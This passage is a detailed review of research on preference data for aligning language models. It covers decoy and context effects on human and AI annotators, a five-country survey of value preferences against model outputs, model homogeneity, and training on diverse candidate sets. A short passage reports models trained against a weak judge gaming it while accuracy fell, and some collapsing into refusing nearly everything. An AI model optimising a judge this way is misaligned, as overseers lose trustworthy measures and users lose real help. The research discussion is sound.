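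HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3-Preference contain only pairs of replies, and the opening turns of Community Alignment contain only sets of four, so researchers can't use them to measure how a third reply changes people's choices. PRISM has sets of different sizes, but its later turns contain new replies, so annotators rarely see the same two replies in both a large set and a small one. Even with better data, a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in a group's combined choices could come from differences between people, as in the similarity effect. For example, Seshadri and colleagues rejected IIA in two widely used datasets of everyday choices, but people with different fixed tastes could have caused those violations.

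A direct test for chatbot replies would hold two replies fixed and randomly assign annotators to see them alone, with a worse version of the first, or with a worse version of the second. None of the experiments described here did this, though it wouldn't be very expensive. If a decoy raised a reply's share from 50% to 58%, as in the invented example, a standard test would need about 600 choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Spreading those choices over many prompts would also show whether the effect is larger on questions of value than on questions of fact.

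### AI judges

Language models now label much preference data, and the other candidates shown also affect their judgments. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked two of Meta's Llama 3 models to rank three answers to a prompt, then replaced one answer with a new one and asked again. They counted how often the replacement reversed the order of the other two answers.

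| Judge | Replaced answer shown last | Replaced answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

This is close to the direct test that should be run on human annotators, because the other two answers stayed the same and kept their order. But the researchers don't report how often a judge reversed its preference when it saw the same three answers twice, so some of the reversals could be random, especially where the two answers were almost equally good. Reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first, which suggests that position matters too.

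The same researchers also compared judging answers in pairs with scoring each one alone. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families judged pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well but differed in style. When the models scored the answers separately on a seven-point scale, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When they saw the two together, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. The researchers also rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly and 9% when it scored them separately.

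Showing people a second answer can change how they judge the first, even when there is no third. Comparing two answers draws attention to whatever differs between them, including style. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but the scores may be stable partly because a coarse scale hides small but real differences in quality.

Liu and He repeated their medical experiment with nine language models and found decoy effects more often than in people. GPT-4o, for example, rated the plausible false article significantly higher on all three topics when the decoy was present. The effects were much less common when each set of articles came in a fresh prompt instead of following the model's earlier ratings. This supports the idea that a judge's memory of earlier items can act as context, at least when the judge is a model whose prompt contains the whole record. The exact figures may be unreliable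 because the published results list some identical averages for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B.

Decoys also affect models that choose between job candidates. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs. For example, one nurse had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. Adding a third nurse, with two and five years, made the first more likely to get the job. The effect appeared in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and five of the six with GPT-4, and a warning about decoys in the prompt didn't remove it. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports similarity, attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, though with some differences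 from the human pattern. Itzhak and colleagues found mixed results for older models, with decoys sometimes making the target less popular.

The hiring experiments resemble the classic ones with products, because two numbers describe each option and the decoy is plainly worse. The Llama 3 test is more relevant to preference data, and in that test the third answer reversed a minority of judgments. Llama 3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are all from 2024 or earlier, so the effect could be quite different in size for current judges. A developer can easily measure it by changing one candidate, running the judge again, and comparing the results with repeated runs on unchanged sets.

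### Choices that people barely hold on to

Context effects are more plausible if people form their preferences while comparing replies than if they already have them. In an experiment from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot replies and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. After comparing two replies about why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant called the reply they had rejected "specific and accurate" because of a claim that only it contained.

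The 91% probably overstates how little people noticed. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who hadn't objected to any at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also matched the participant's original choice rather than the reply on the page. Participants may have assumed the website had made a mistake, or that objecting wasn't part of the job.

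More importantly for candidate sets, each swap came after the participant had chosen. The experiment shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, which suggests that many had no strong reason for their original choice, although a person can also make a reliable choice and forget it a moment later. Because every participant saw a plain pair and Wu didn't vary the candidates, the experiment doesn't show that other replies would have changed what people chose.

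Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the choices reversed at random, to test the effect of unreliable labels. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies halved for a small model when 16% of the labels were reversed, and for a larger model when 33% were. Yet reversing 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The usual accuracy check might therefore miss a context effect that altered one choice in ten. Such an effect could be even harder to detect than random errors, because it would also occur in the held-out test data.

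Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were about 13 points lower on average. Removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

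Their errors evidently don't cancel out, so the choice of annotators can change the result, as can the choice of candidates. But the annotators rated single prompts with no competing replies, so the ratings don't show how a candidate set affects a choice. The remaining raters also may not have been more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent, and removing everyone else would make the verdicts harsher without making them more accurate.

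The second dataset was PRISM, where some participants happened to rate the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which such ratings differed by at least 15 points, and attributed more than half of them to people having no real preference about the reply.

The ratings may also have differed because PRISM's opening turns show up to four replies together. If the greeting appeared once beside three lively replies and once beside three dull ones, a participant might reasonably have rated it differently to mark the contrast. The 44 cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, since the researchers selected them for their large differences. An analysis of all the repeated ratings, including those that agreed, could test whether a reply's rating falls when the replies beside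 it are better.

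## What people choose and what models offer: survey evidence

Other candidates can affect how annotators judge a reply only if annotators see that reply. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey to find out whether people want replies that models seldom write. They asked 15,000 people to choose among replies that differed in values, and had 21 language models answer the same prompts.

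### The survey and the scoring

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?", "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each person saw 20 of these prompts, chosen at random, and picked a favourite from four short replies to each one.

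One of the four responses was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The same model wrote the other three when told to take different positions on a particular dimension of values. The researchers selected these three by hand, one from each end of the dimension and one balanced reply between them.

For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which stress these less and reason and individual autonomy more. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

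Zhang and colleagues chose these two dimensions after a preliminary study in which about 200 people per country wrote the replies they wanted to some of the prompts. The two dimensions stood out in those replies, so the researchers are less likely to have imposed categories nobody cared about, although the samples were small and unrepresentative.

A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. A person's score was the average over all their choices on that dimension, so someone who picked one traditional reply, one balanced reply and two secular-rational ones scored 0.625. The second dimension worked the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival. The main analysis excluded choices of the default reply.

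The 21 models answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, without any instruction about values. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the balanced reply from the survey. An answer scored 1 if GPT-4o rated it more secular-rational than the balanced reply, 0 if more traditional, and 0.5 for a tie. Averaging over the prompts gave each model 20 scores on each dimension.

### Where people and models fell

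In all five countries, people's scores clustered around "balanced" but spread into all four quadrants formed by the two dimensions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models align with only 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at or above both. This method is generous, because a single low-scoring model can lower the cutoff, and a person who scores 1 on both dimensions counts as covered even if no model scores that high. The figure therefore doesn't mean that models give 41% of people the answer they want.

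The countries differed less than the World Values Survey might suggest. Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, on which countries differ widely. For requests such as travel tips and help with writing, the dimensions did not explain differences between countries, and nearly all the variation was within countries.

The language of the prompt made more difference to the models. In French, Italian and Portuguese, they still leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, though with more scatter. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity. When asked in Hindi, it wrote about free access, neutrality, accuracy and saving time. The 41% figure applies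 only to English, the language of most preference data.

### What four draws contain

For preference data, the mix of replies in each candidate set matters more than a model's average. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how often four independent draws from one model included at least one answer of each kind. Their figure caption and main text don't quite agree on the result. The caption gives average coverage of 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values, so 85% of sets had no traditional answer and 70% had no survival answer. The main text gives 60–80% as the share of sets that lacked a traditional or survival answer. That may be a typical range across models, but the caption's figures are better for calculations because they give a separate average for each value.

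A coverage of 15% implies that traditional answers are rare in individual draws. If draws are independent and equally likely to be traditional, the chance that all four lack a traditional answer is 0.85, so:

chance that one draw is traditional = 1 − 0.85^(1/4) ≈ 4%

chance that two draws differ in kind = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 8%

An annotator would therefore choose between a traditional answer and a secular-rational one in only about one random pair in 13. By the same calculation, 9% of draws would express survival values, and 16% of pairs would offer a choice between a survival answer and a self-expression one.

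Real prompts differ in how often they produce traditional answers, but this usually makes little difference to the share of mixed pairs or lowers it. If a model always gave traditional answers to 15% of prompts and never to the rest, coverage would still be 15%, but no two answers to the same prompt would form a mixed pair. No pattern of variation across prompts can raise the share of mixed pairs above 8.3%. Someone who judged 19 pairs of answers, the median number of comparisons for a PRISM participant, would reveal this preference in only one or two of them.

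Zhang and colleagues also sampled at lower temperatures and found that coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. Even at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times with "Of course!" and a question about what was on the user's mind.

### Noise in the human scores

Each person's score rests on far fewer choices than each model's score. Participants saw 20 prompts each, about 14 of which concerned the two dimensions. American participants chose the default reply 61% of the time, and the main analysis excludes those choices. If the default was equally popular on every prompt, that leaves five or six choices per person, or about three on each dimension. A model's score averages its answers to all the prompts on that dimension, so it varies much less by chance.

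With so few choices per person, random picks would produce a wide spread. If everyone chose at random among the three curated replies, three times on each dimension, scores would cluster around 0.5. About 14% of people would fall strictly inside each quadrant, and the rest would lie on the lines between quadrants. About 40% would score at least 0.5 on both dimensions. If the lowest model scores were also about 0.5, a population with no stable values would produce nearly the reported 41%.

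People did not simply pick at random, because the default would then have won only 25% of the time. But we can't tell from the spread of scores how many people consistently want traditional replies. It would be better to test whether people who pick a traditional reply to one prompt tend to pick one for other prompts. Noise is a much weaker explanation for the models' position, since random variation wouldn't push 21 models into the same quadrant.

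### The default reply and the judge

Leaving out the default could also move human scores away from the models. Llama's default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so a person with those values often had two suitable replies. If they picked the default, the analysis dropped that choice, and their score came from the times they preferred another reply. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default because counting it gives one end of the dimension two of the four replies. With the default included, scores leaned towards self-expression but stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational, and many people in every country remained on the survival side.

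Neither analysis shows what people would have chosen from the three curated replies alone. Excluding the choices of the default reply assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the people who rejected the default may differ from those who took it. People may also have chosen for reasons unrelated to values, such as clarity or tone, and they were judging replies to somebody else's question.

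The scale works differently for people and models. A person could score 0.5 by choosing the balanced reply. For models, the judge compared each pair in both orders and recorded a tie only when the two verdicts conflicted with equal probability. An answer slightly more secular-rational than the balanced reply therefore usually scored 1, just as a strongly secular one did. This exaggerates how far the models are from the middle, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them lean the same way.

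GPT-4o also made labelling errors. On the curated replies, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80–84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language. Random errors at a rate of 20% would put at least one wrongly labelled "traditional" answer in 59% of sets even if a model never wrote one. Measured coverage was only 15%, so the coverage figures can't contain random errors at that rate. A more serious possibility is that GPT-4o tends to miss traditional answers. If it missed half of them, 8% of draws would be traditional instead of 4%, and coverage would be 28%, which would still leave nearly three quarters of sets without a traditional answer.

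The low coverage finding therefore looks more reliable than the 41% figure. Its main weakness is that the 21 models date from early 2025 or before, and later models may answer differently.

### A minority of people or a minority of outputs

Leaving out a traditional reply does little harm if almost nobody wants one, and the survey gives a rough estimate of how many people do. Because human scores centred on "balanced", people must have chosen the two ends of each dimension about equally often. The last column of the table shows the share each curated reply would get if the three were equally popular.

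| Country | Chose the default | Chose a curated reply | Share for each curated reply, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 39% | 13% |
| Italy | 53% | 47% | 16% |
| France | 51% | 49% | 16% |
| Brazil | 45% | 55% | 18% |
| India | 35% | 65% | 22% |

If nobody had picked the balanced reply, each end would have received half of the curated choices, or about 20% in the United States. Americans probably chose the traditional reply between 13% and 20% of the time on the relevant prompts. That is a minority, but it is three to five times the 4% of English model draws that were traditional. The gap is smaller for survival values, because about 9% of draws expressed them.

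These estimates assume that the default was equally popular on all prompts. They also depend on which other responses were shown. Some people who chose the default might have chosen the traditional reply over a secular one, and the exact shares would change with a different default. Still, the default's popularity is evidence against the simple claim that models ignore what most people want. In the United States, Italy and France, people chose it over three alternatives more than half the time.

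The same average share could come from different people choosing the traditional reply each time or from the same people always choosing it. If every choice had a 16% chance of going to the traditional reply, 70% of people would pick such a reply at least once over seven prompts, which would mean that most users occasionally want something models seldom offer. If instead the same 16% of people wanted such a reply every time, models would be serving a particular group badly.

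In their research survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish covering the range of views people hold from matching how common each view is, and insist that any claim to do either must name the people it refers to. Coverage matters more for preference data, because annotators' choices can show how popular a view is if it appears among the candidates often enough. If 4% of responses were traditional, about 770 of 10,000 random pairs would set a traditional response against a non-traditional one. If annotators preferred the traditional response in 20% of those, the data would contain about 150 examples of it winning, spread over every topic in the dataset.

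Wu and Bodhwani also warn that varied output may include views nobody in the relevant population supports. The survey partly addresses this concern, because people in all five countries chose the traditional and survival replies. But like any survey with a closed list of replies, it doesn't show that people would have missed those replies if the researchers had left them out.

### Whether other models would fill the gap

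In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' answers differ, using 100 open-ended prompts from real users. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of more than 70 models, and report 25 of the models in detail. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and unrelated texts score near 0.

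Answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. When Jiang and colleagues pooled all the answers to a prompt and picked the 50 most alike, they came from about eight models on average.

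The meaning of a 0.8 score depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated prompts score only 0.1 to 0.2, but almost any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher because they share a subject. The current version of the paper therefore treats the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale and no longer as a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter comparison with pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. For the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief.

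Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original experiment, about 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but the share of pairs above 0.8 was still two to three times as high in the original experiment.

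Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of metaphors, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In Schaeffer and colleagues' new sample from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85% of the answers that offered a single metaphor used the river. The weaver was one of many rarer metaphors. The answers were therefore concentrated, as Jiang and colleagues had found, but around one metaphor rather than two. Four answers drawn at random from that pool would all use the river 52% of the time, even though they could come from four different models. The newer models were also about as repetitive as the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

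These experiments lack a human comparison. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might also favour that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them, so they did not use the answers as a baseline.

The baseline can determine whether models appear to agree too much. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Models seemed to make strongly related mistakes when the analysis accounted only for each model's overall accuracy. When it also accounted for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed. But the difficulty estimates came from the same models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, shared mistakes made questions look hard, and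 the researchers could see the agreement between those models only after adding models from other companies.

Their result doesn't transfer directly to questions of value, which have no correct answer and no difficulty in this sense. But it supports comparing models with people, as Zhang and colleagues did, when the purpose is to learn what people want. Two experiments from 2026 make such comparisons with simpler tasks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of language models picked the same option 58% of the time when they gained nothing by matching, compared with 14% for pairs of people. When participants had a reason to differ, agreement fell to 27% for models and 4% for people.

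Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. The models included GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. For "Name a tree", 95% of all answers were "oak". In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Removing the smaller and more unusual models made the results slightly more concentrated.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with an older study in which American students listed examples of each category. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. With one vote per model, the models' answers in the 14 categories with full human data were as varied as 2.2 equally popular options, and the students' answers were as varied as 8.9. The models almost never gave some answers that were common among students. For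 example, 14% of students named "orange" as their first fruit, but only three of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

When models avoided the most common answer, they also tended to give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup were mustard. Adding a model that avoids the most common answer may therefore add one common alternative but miss the rest.

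The comparison with students is imperfect because they came from one narrow group, answered around 2004, and were listing as many examples as they could. The usual pattern reversed in one category. When asked for a country, 66% of students named their own, the United States, while models named it in two of 820 answers. Some human answers depend on where a person lives, and models have no home country.

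One-word categories are also very different from advice about grief or family. The most varied of the 96 categories was "virtue", where the top answer, honesty, made up only 23% of answers. Strong agreement about trees and condiments is good evidence that different models share habits, but it doesn't show how many of them would offer a religious reply. The survey's coverage counts are more direct evidence of that, and repeating them with current models would require only the same prompts and a better-tested judge.

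## Experiments that train models on different candidate sets

Traditional replies were rare in the survey's sets of model answers, but a few examples might be enough for training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of one preference dataset that differed only in their candidate responses. They used the same prompts, source of labels and four training methods for each version.

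### Negatively correlated sampling

Community Alignment's joint responses come from negatively correlated sampling, which makes a candidate set less likely to include several responses of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues did this by prompting a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one output, so it can make each response different from the ones before it. The prompt doesn't name any of the values the researchers measured.

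GPT-4o, for example, had answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!" four times. Under the new instruction, it offered to talk through the unfinished task in one reply, suggested working on it for just five minutes in another, and defended slowing down in a third. Averaged over the models, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60% on the survey's everyday prompts, and the share for survival values rose from 30% to 53%. With independent draws, a set would need at least 23 responses to reach 60% for traditional values.

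Negative correlation explains only part of this gain. Suppose a model wrote traditional replies to each prompt as often as before, but spread them over as many sets as possible. A kind of reply with probability p in each draw could then appear in at most a share 4p of the sets, compared with 1 − (1 − p)⁴ under independent sampling. This can raise coverage by a factor of at most 1.46, from 15% to 22% for traditional values and from 30% to 44% for survival values. The observed gain is larger, so the models must also have written such replies more often, which means the instruction changes the weight of each kind of response as well as its coverage.

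### Retraining on PRISM prompts

The training experiment used opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. Each prompt had three alternative candidate sets:

- independent draws from Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1
- the original PRISM responses, which are independent draws from 21 models
- four responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together under the instruction above

GPT-4o acted as an annotator who cares about a single value. It compared the candidates in pairs, and the response with the best record became the chosen one. The researchers did this separately for tradition, secular-rational, self-expression and survival values.

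They then tried to move two Llama models towards each value in four ways. Prompt steering leaves the model unchanged and shows it ten example prompts with their chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses. DPO continues from the fine-tuned model and trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, also continues from the fine-tuned model. The model writes four answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with a candidate from the dataset.

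Finally, GPT-4o compared the adapted and original models' answers to the test prompts. A win rate of 50% means no overall movement towards the value. The table averages the published results over both Llama models and all four values.

| Method | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
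| DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the results for the three fine-tuning methods as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%. This fits most of the results, but win rates differ from one value to another. The next table gives the lowest and highest win rates among the six fine-tuned models for each value.

| Value | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, written together |
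|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Using 21 models did help with survival values. The standard errors there are about one percentage point, so win rates of 60–65% are clearly above chance. The jointly written sets did best in every fine-tuning run, but not in every prompting comparison. When the smaller Llama model was steered towards survival values by prompt, it scored 43% with examples from the joint sets and 49% with examples from the original PRISM responses.

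### Why favoured values gained too

Models needed more varied candidates to learn secular-rational values, even though they already favour them, because training depends on the difference between the chosen response and the others. If all four responses are equally secular, GPT-4o has to declare ties, and the dataset then marks an arbitrary one as chosen. An annotator who wants secular replies and one who wants traditional replies would therefore produce much the same data. When the set includes a traditional reply and a strongly secular one, their choices differ, and training can move the model in either direction.

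The published standard errors suggest that ties were common. With 608 test prompts and no ties, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Many of the reported errors are 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is possible only if most comparisons were ties. If each prompt was compared once and a tie counted as half a win, about 6% of comparisons had a winner when the smaller Llama model was trained with DPO towards secular-rational values on independent draws from one model. The share was about 9% with the PRISM responses and 45% with the joint sets.

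In that last case, the overall win rate was 70%, but the trained model won more than 90% of the comparisons that were not ties. Many PRISM prompts probably have little to do with secular or traditional values, so even a successful method could not reach a win rate near 100%. This may be why secular-rational values show the smallest gains. The original models' answers are also already fairly secular, which leaves less room for improvement.

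### The same judge for labels and scores

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the trained models. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it matched their labels 85.8% of the time on secular versus traditional values and 78.3% of the time on self-expression versus survival values. These errors don't undermine the negative result, because the experiment tested whether models could learn GPT-4o's preferences, whatever they were, and models trained on ordinary candidates mostly couldn't.

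The positive result is harder to interpret. The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference about values from the joint sets, but not that people would be happier with the trained model, since GPT-4o ignored everything except one value. A real annotator also cares about accuracy and clarity, and might want a traditional answer about a family quarrel but not about gardening. Each training set also represented a single imaginary annotator, so the experiment didn't test how to combine the choices of people who disagree.

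A model can also do better by the judge's standard while getting worse in other ways. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against a weak judge often beat their starting version in more than 90% of comparisons, while their accuracy on standard tests sometimes fell by over 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar danger with GRPO, where some models trained on the ordinary sets collapsed into refusals, answering almost everything with "no".

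To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, separately for each model, value and dataset. The penalty was often at least four times as strong for the ordinary sets as for the joint ones, which by itself would hold back the models trained on ordinary sets. But in several cases the penalties were equal, and the gap remained. With traditional values and equal penalties, the smaller model won 51% of comparisons after training with independent draws from one model and 83% after training with the joint sets. For the larger model, the figures were 62% and 79%. The DPO runs avoid the problem because each model and value had one setting for all three datasets.

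Independent draws from Llama 3.3 70B are a better comparison for the joint sets than the original PRISM responses, which are much shorter and come from different, often weaker, models. When Llama 3.3 70B generates both sets, the main difference is the instruction. But the instruction changes coverage, weighting and the contrast between responses at once, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The instruction also specifies diversity in values, which the test measures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, and that they would ideally show gains for many other types of preference.

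### Learning about responses that nobody compared

A missing response may do little harm if a model can learn what people like from other prompts. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a step of DPO training doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the comparisons. The proof assumes that the model can adjust each response separately, which a real network can't, so it only partly answers how much a missing response matters.

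The PRISM experiment tested whether real networks generalise, since all the test prompts were new. If PRISM prompts resemble those in the survey, about 800 of the 5,463 sets of independent draws contained a traditional response, and the judge would usually have chosen it. Yet after supervised fine-tuning or DPO on those 5,463 sets, both Llama models stayed within about one point of 50% for traditional values. One likely reason is that in the other 4,600 or so sets, the chosen response was only the least secular of four similar ones, so most of the training still favoured the usual answer.

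None of the four methods trained a separate reward model, which might have learned more from those 800 sets. In the GRPO runs, however, GPT-4o scored the answers directly, effectively serving as a reward model that already recognised traditional replies to any prompt. These runs still reached win rates of only 51% and 62% when the candidates were independent draws from one model. GRPO can reward only what the model writes, so it has few traditional replies to reward if the model rarely writes them. Recognising good responses is therefore not always enough to teach a model to produce them, though longer training or a different method might do better.

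Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, assume that people judge a response by a limited number of underlying qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length. Under this assumption, a reward model can generalise to a new response provided that its training data include other responses with the same combination of qualities. The authors call this condition latent positivity. Predictions become unreliable if a combination is rare or if one quality always comes with another.

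A second experiment in the paper used HH-RLHF, in which the annotators who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness wrote provocative ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether reward models could predict what each group would prefer on the other group's prompts, and checked the predictions against artificial labels. When the training data contained no examples of these crossovers, three types of reward model got only 54–55% of them right. The best model reached 59% when a tenth of the training examples were crossovers, and 64% with an even mixture. On each group's own prompts, accuracy was 64–68% even without crossovers in training, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

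### When two qualities vary together

Even if every kind of response appears among the candidates, the data may not show why people prefer one. Suppose a model's complete answers are nearly always long. Annotators who choose them may want completeness, or they may like long answers. Separating the two explanations requires short complete answers or long incomplete ones, which the model seldom writes.

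Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this effect with UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers from several models, each of which has scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They made up an annotator whose reward for an answer was:

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

The reward model was trained on the texts and the annotator's choices, but not on the scores or the formula. If one answer scores 5 on both qualities and another scores 2 on both, the annotator picks the first, but so would someone with the opposite weights. A more informative pair has one answer that scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following, and another that scores 2 and 4. This annotator's rewards for them are 2.75 and 3.5, so the annotator picks the second. With the weights reversed, the rewards would be 4.25 and 2.5, and the annotator would pick the first.

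The researchers drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs from the same collection, varying how strongly the differences in the two qualities were correlated. They used the same labelling rule for all four sets. The table's second column gives the expected share of training pairs in which the two qualities favour different answers, calculated with the paper's formula, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation and the differences are normally distributed.

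| Correlation in training | Pairs in conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder whichever set a model is trained on, so the fairest comparison is between rows in the last column, where accuracy falls by 6.7 points. On new pairs that resemble the training data, it falls by only 1.7 points, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would hardly notice the drop. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback collection is 0.63, so the third row is close to what ordinary data would produce.

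Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this is a statistical problem, because a model would eventually learn the right weights from enough data as long as some conflicting pairs exist. The experiment may also exaggerate the loss for a modern reward model, because the researchers trained a small network on fixed embeddings without adjusting the language model itself. But the candidates caused the loss, since the annotator's preferences were identical in all four rows. The same could happen with the grief prompt. If religious replies are usually warmer than secular ones, a preference for warmth will look partly like a preference for religion. Asking a model for diverse values doesn't rule this out, because the model may give each value its own tone.

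### Choosing which pairs to label

Other researchers have kept a large pool of responses fixed and varied which two they used for each prompt. They wanted better performance for the same labelling effort, not a wider range of values, but their results also show how much the choice of pairs can matter when the standard for judging them stays the same.

Pan and colleagues used one reward model to sort responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. They then trained with DPO and tested the result on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response was rejected. In another comparison, they kept the chosen responses identical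 and used worse rejected ones to widen the gap in quality, which added at most 1.4 points.

These results suggest that the gap between the two responses matters little, but *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a large effect. The researchers drew 200 responses per prompt from the model they were training, scored them with a fixed reward model, and tried 21 ways of picking a pair. For Llama 3 8B, the best method paired a response two standard deviations above the average score with one two standard deviations below. The model trained on these pairs scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the average, the model scored 34.6%.

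The two findings are compatible if training needs some minimum contrast between responses and gains little from more. Pan and colleagues suggest this explanation. Their responses came from several sources, so even the narrower gaps may have been wide enough, whereas two high-scoring responses from a single model can be almost the same.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more rules on a more varied pool of responses, which came from 30 models answering the same prompts. They used each set of pairs to train both a language model, with DPO, and a separate reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model, in points out of 100. The language model's figure is an average over four tests, including mathematics and truthfulness. The reward model's figure comes from RewardBench 2, which tests whether the model scores good responses above bad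 ones.

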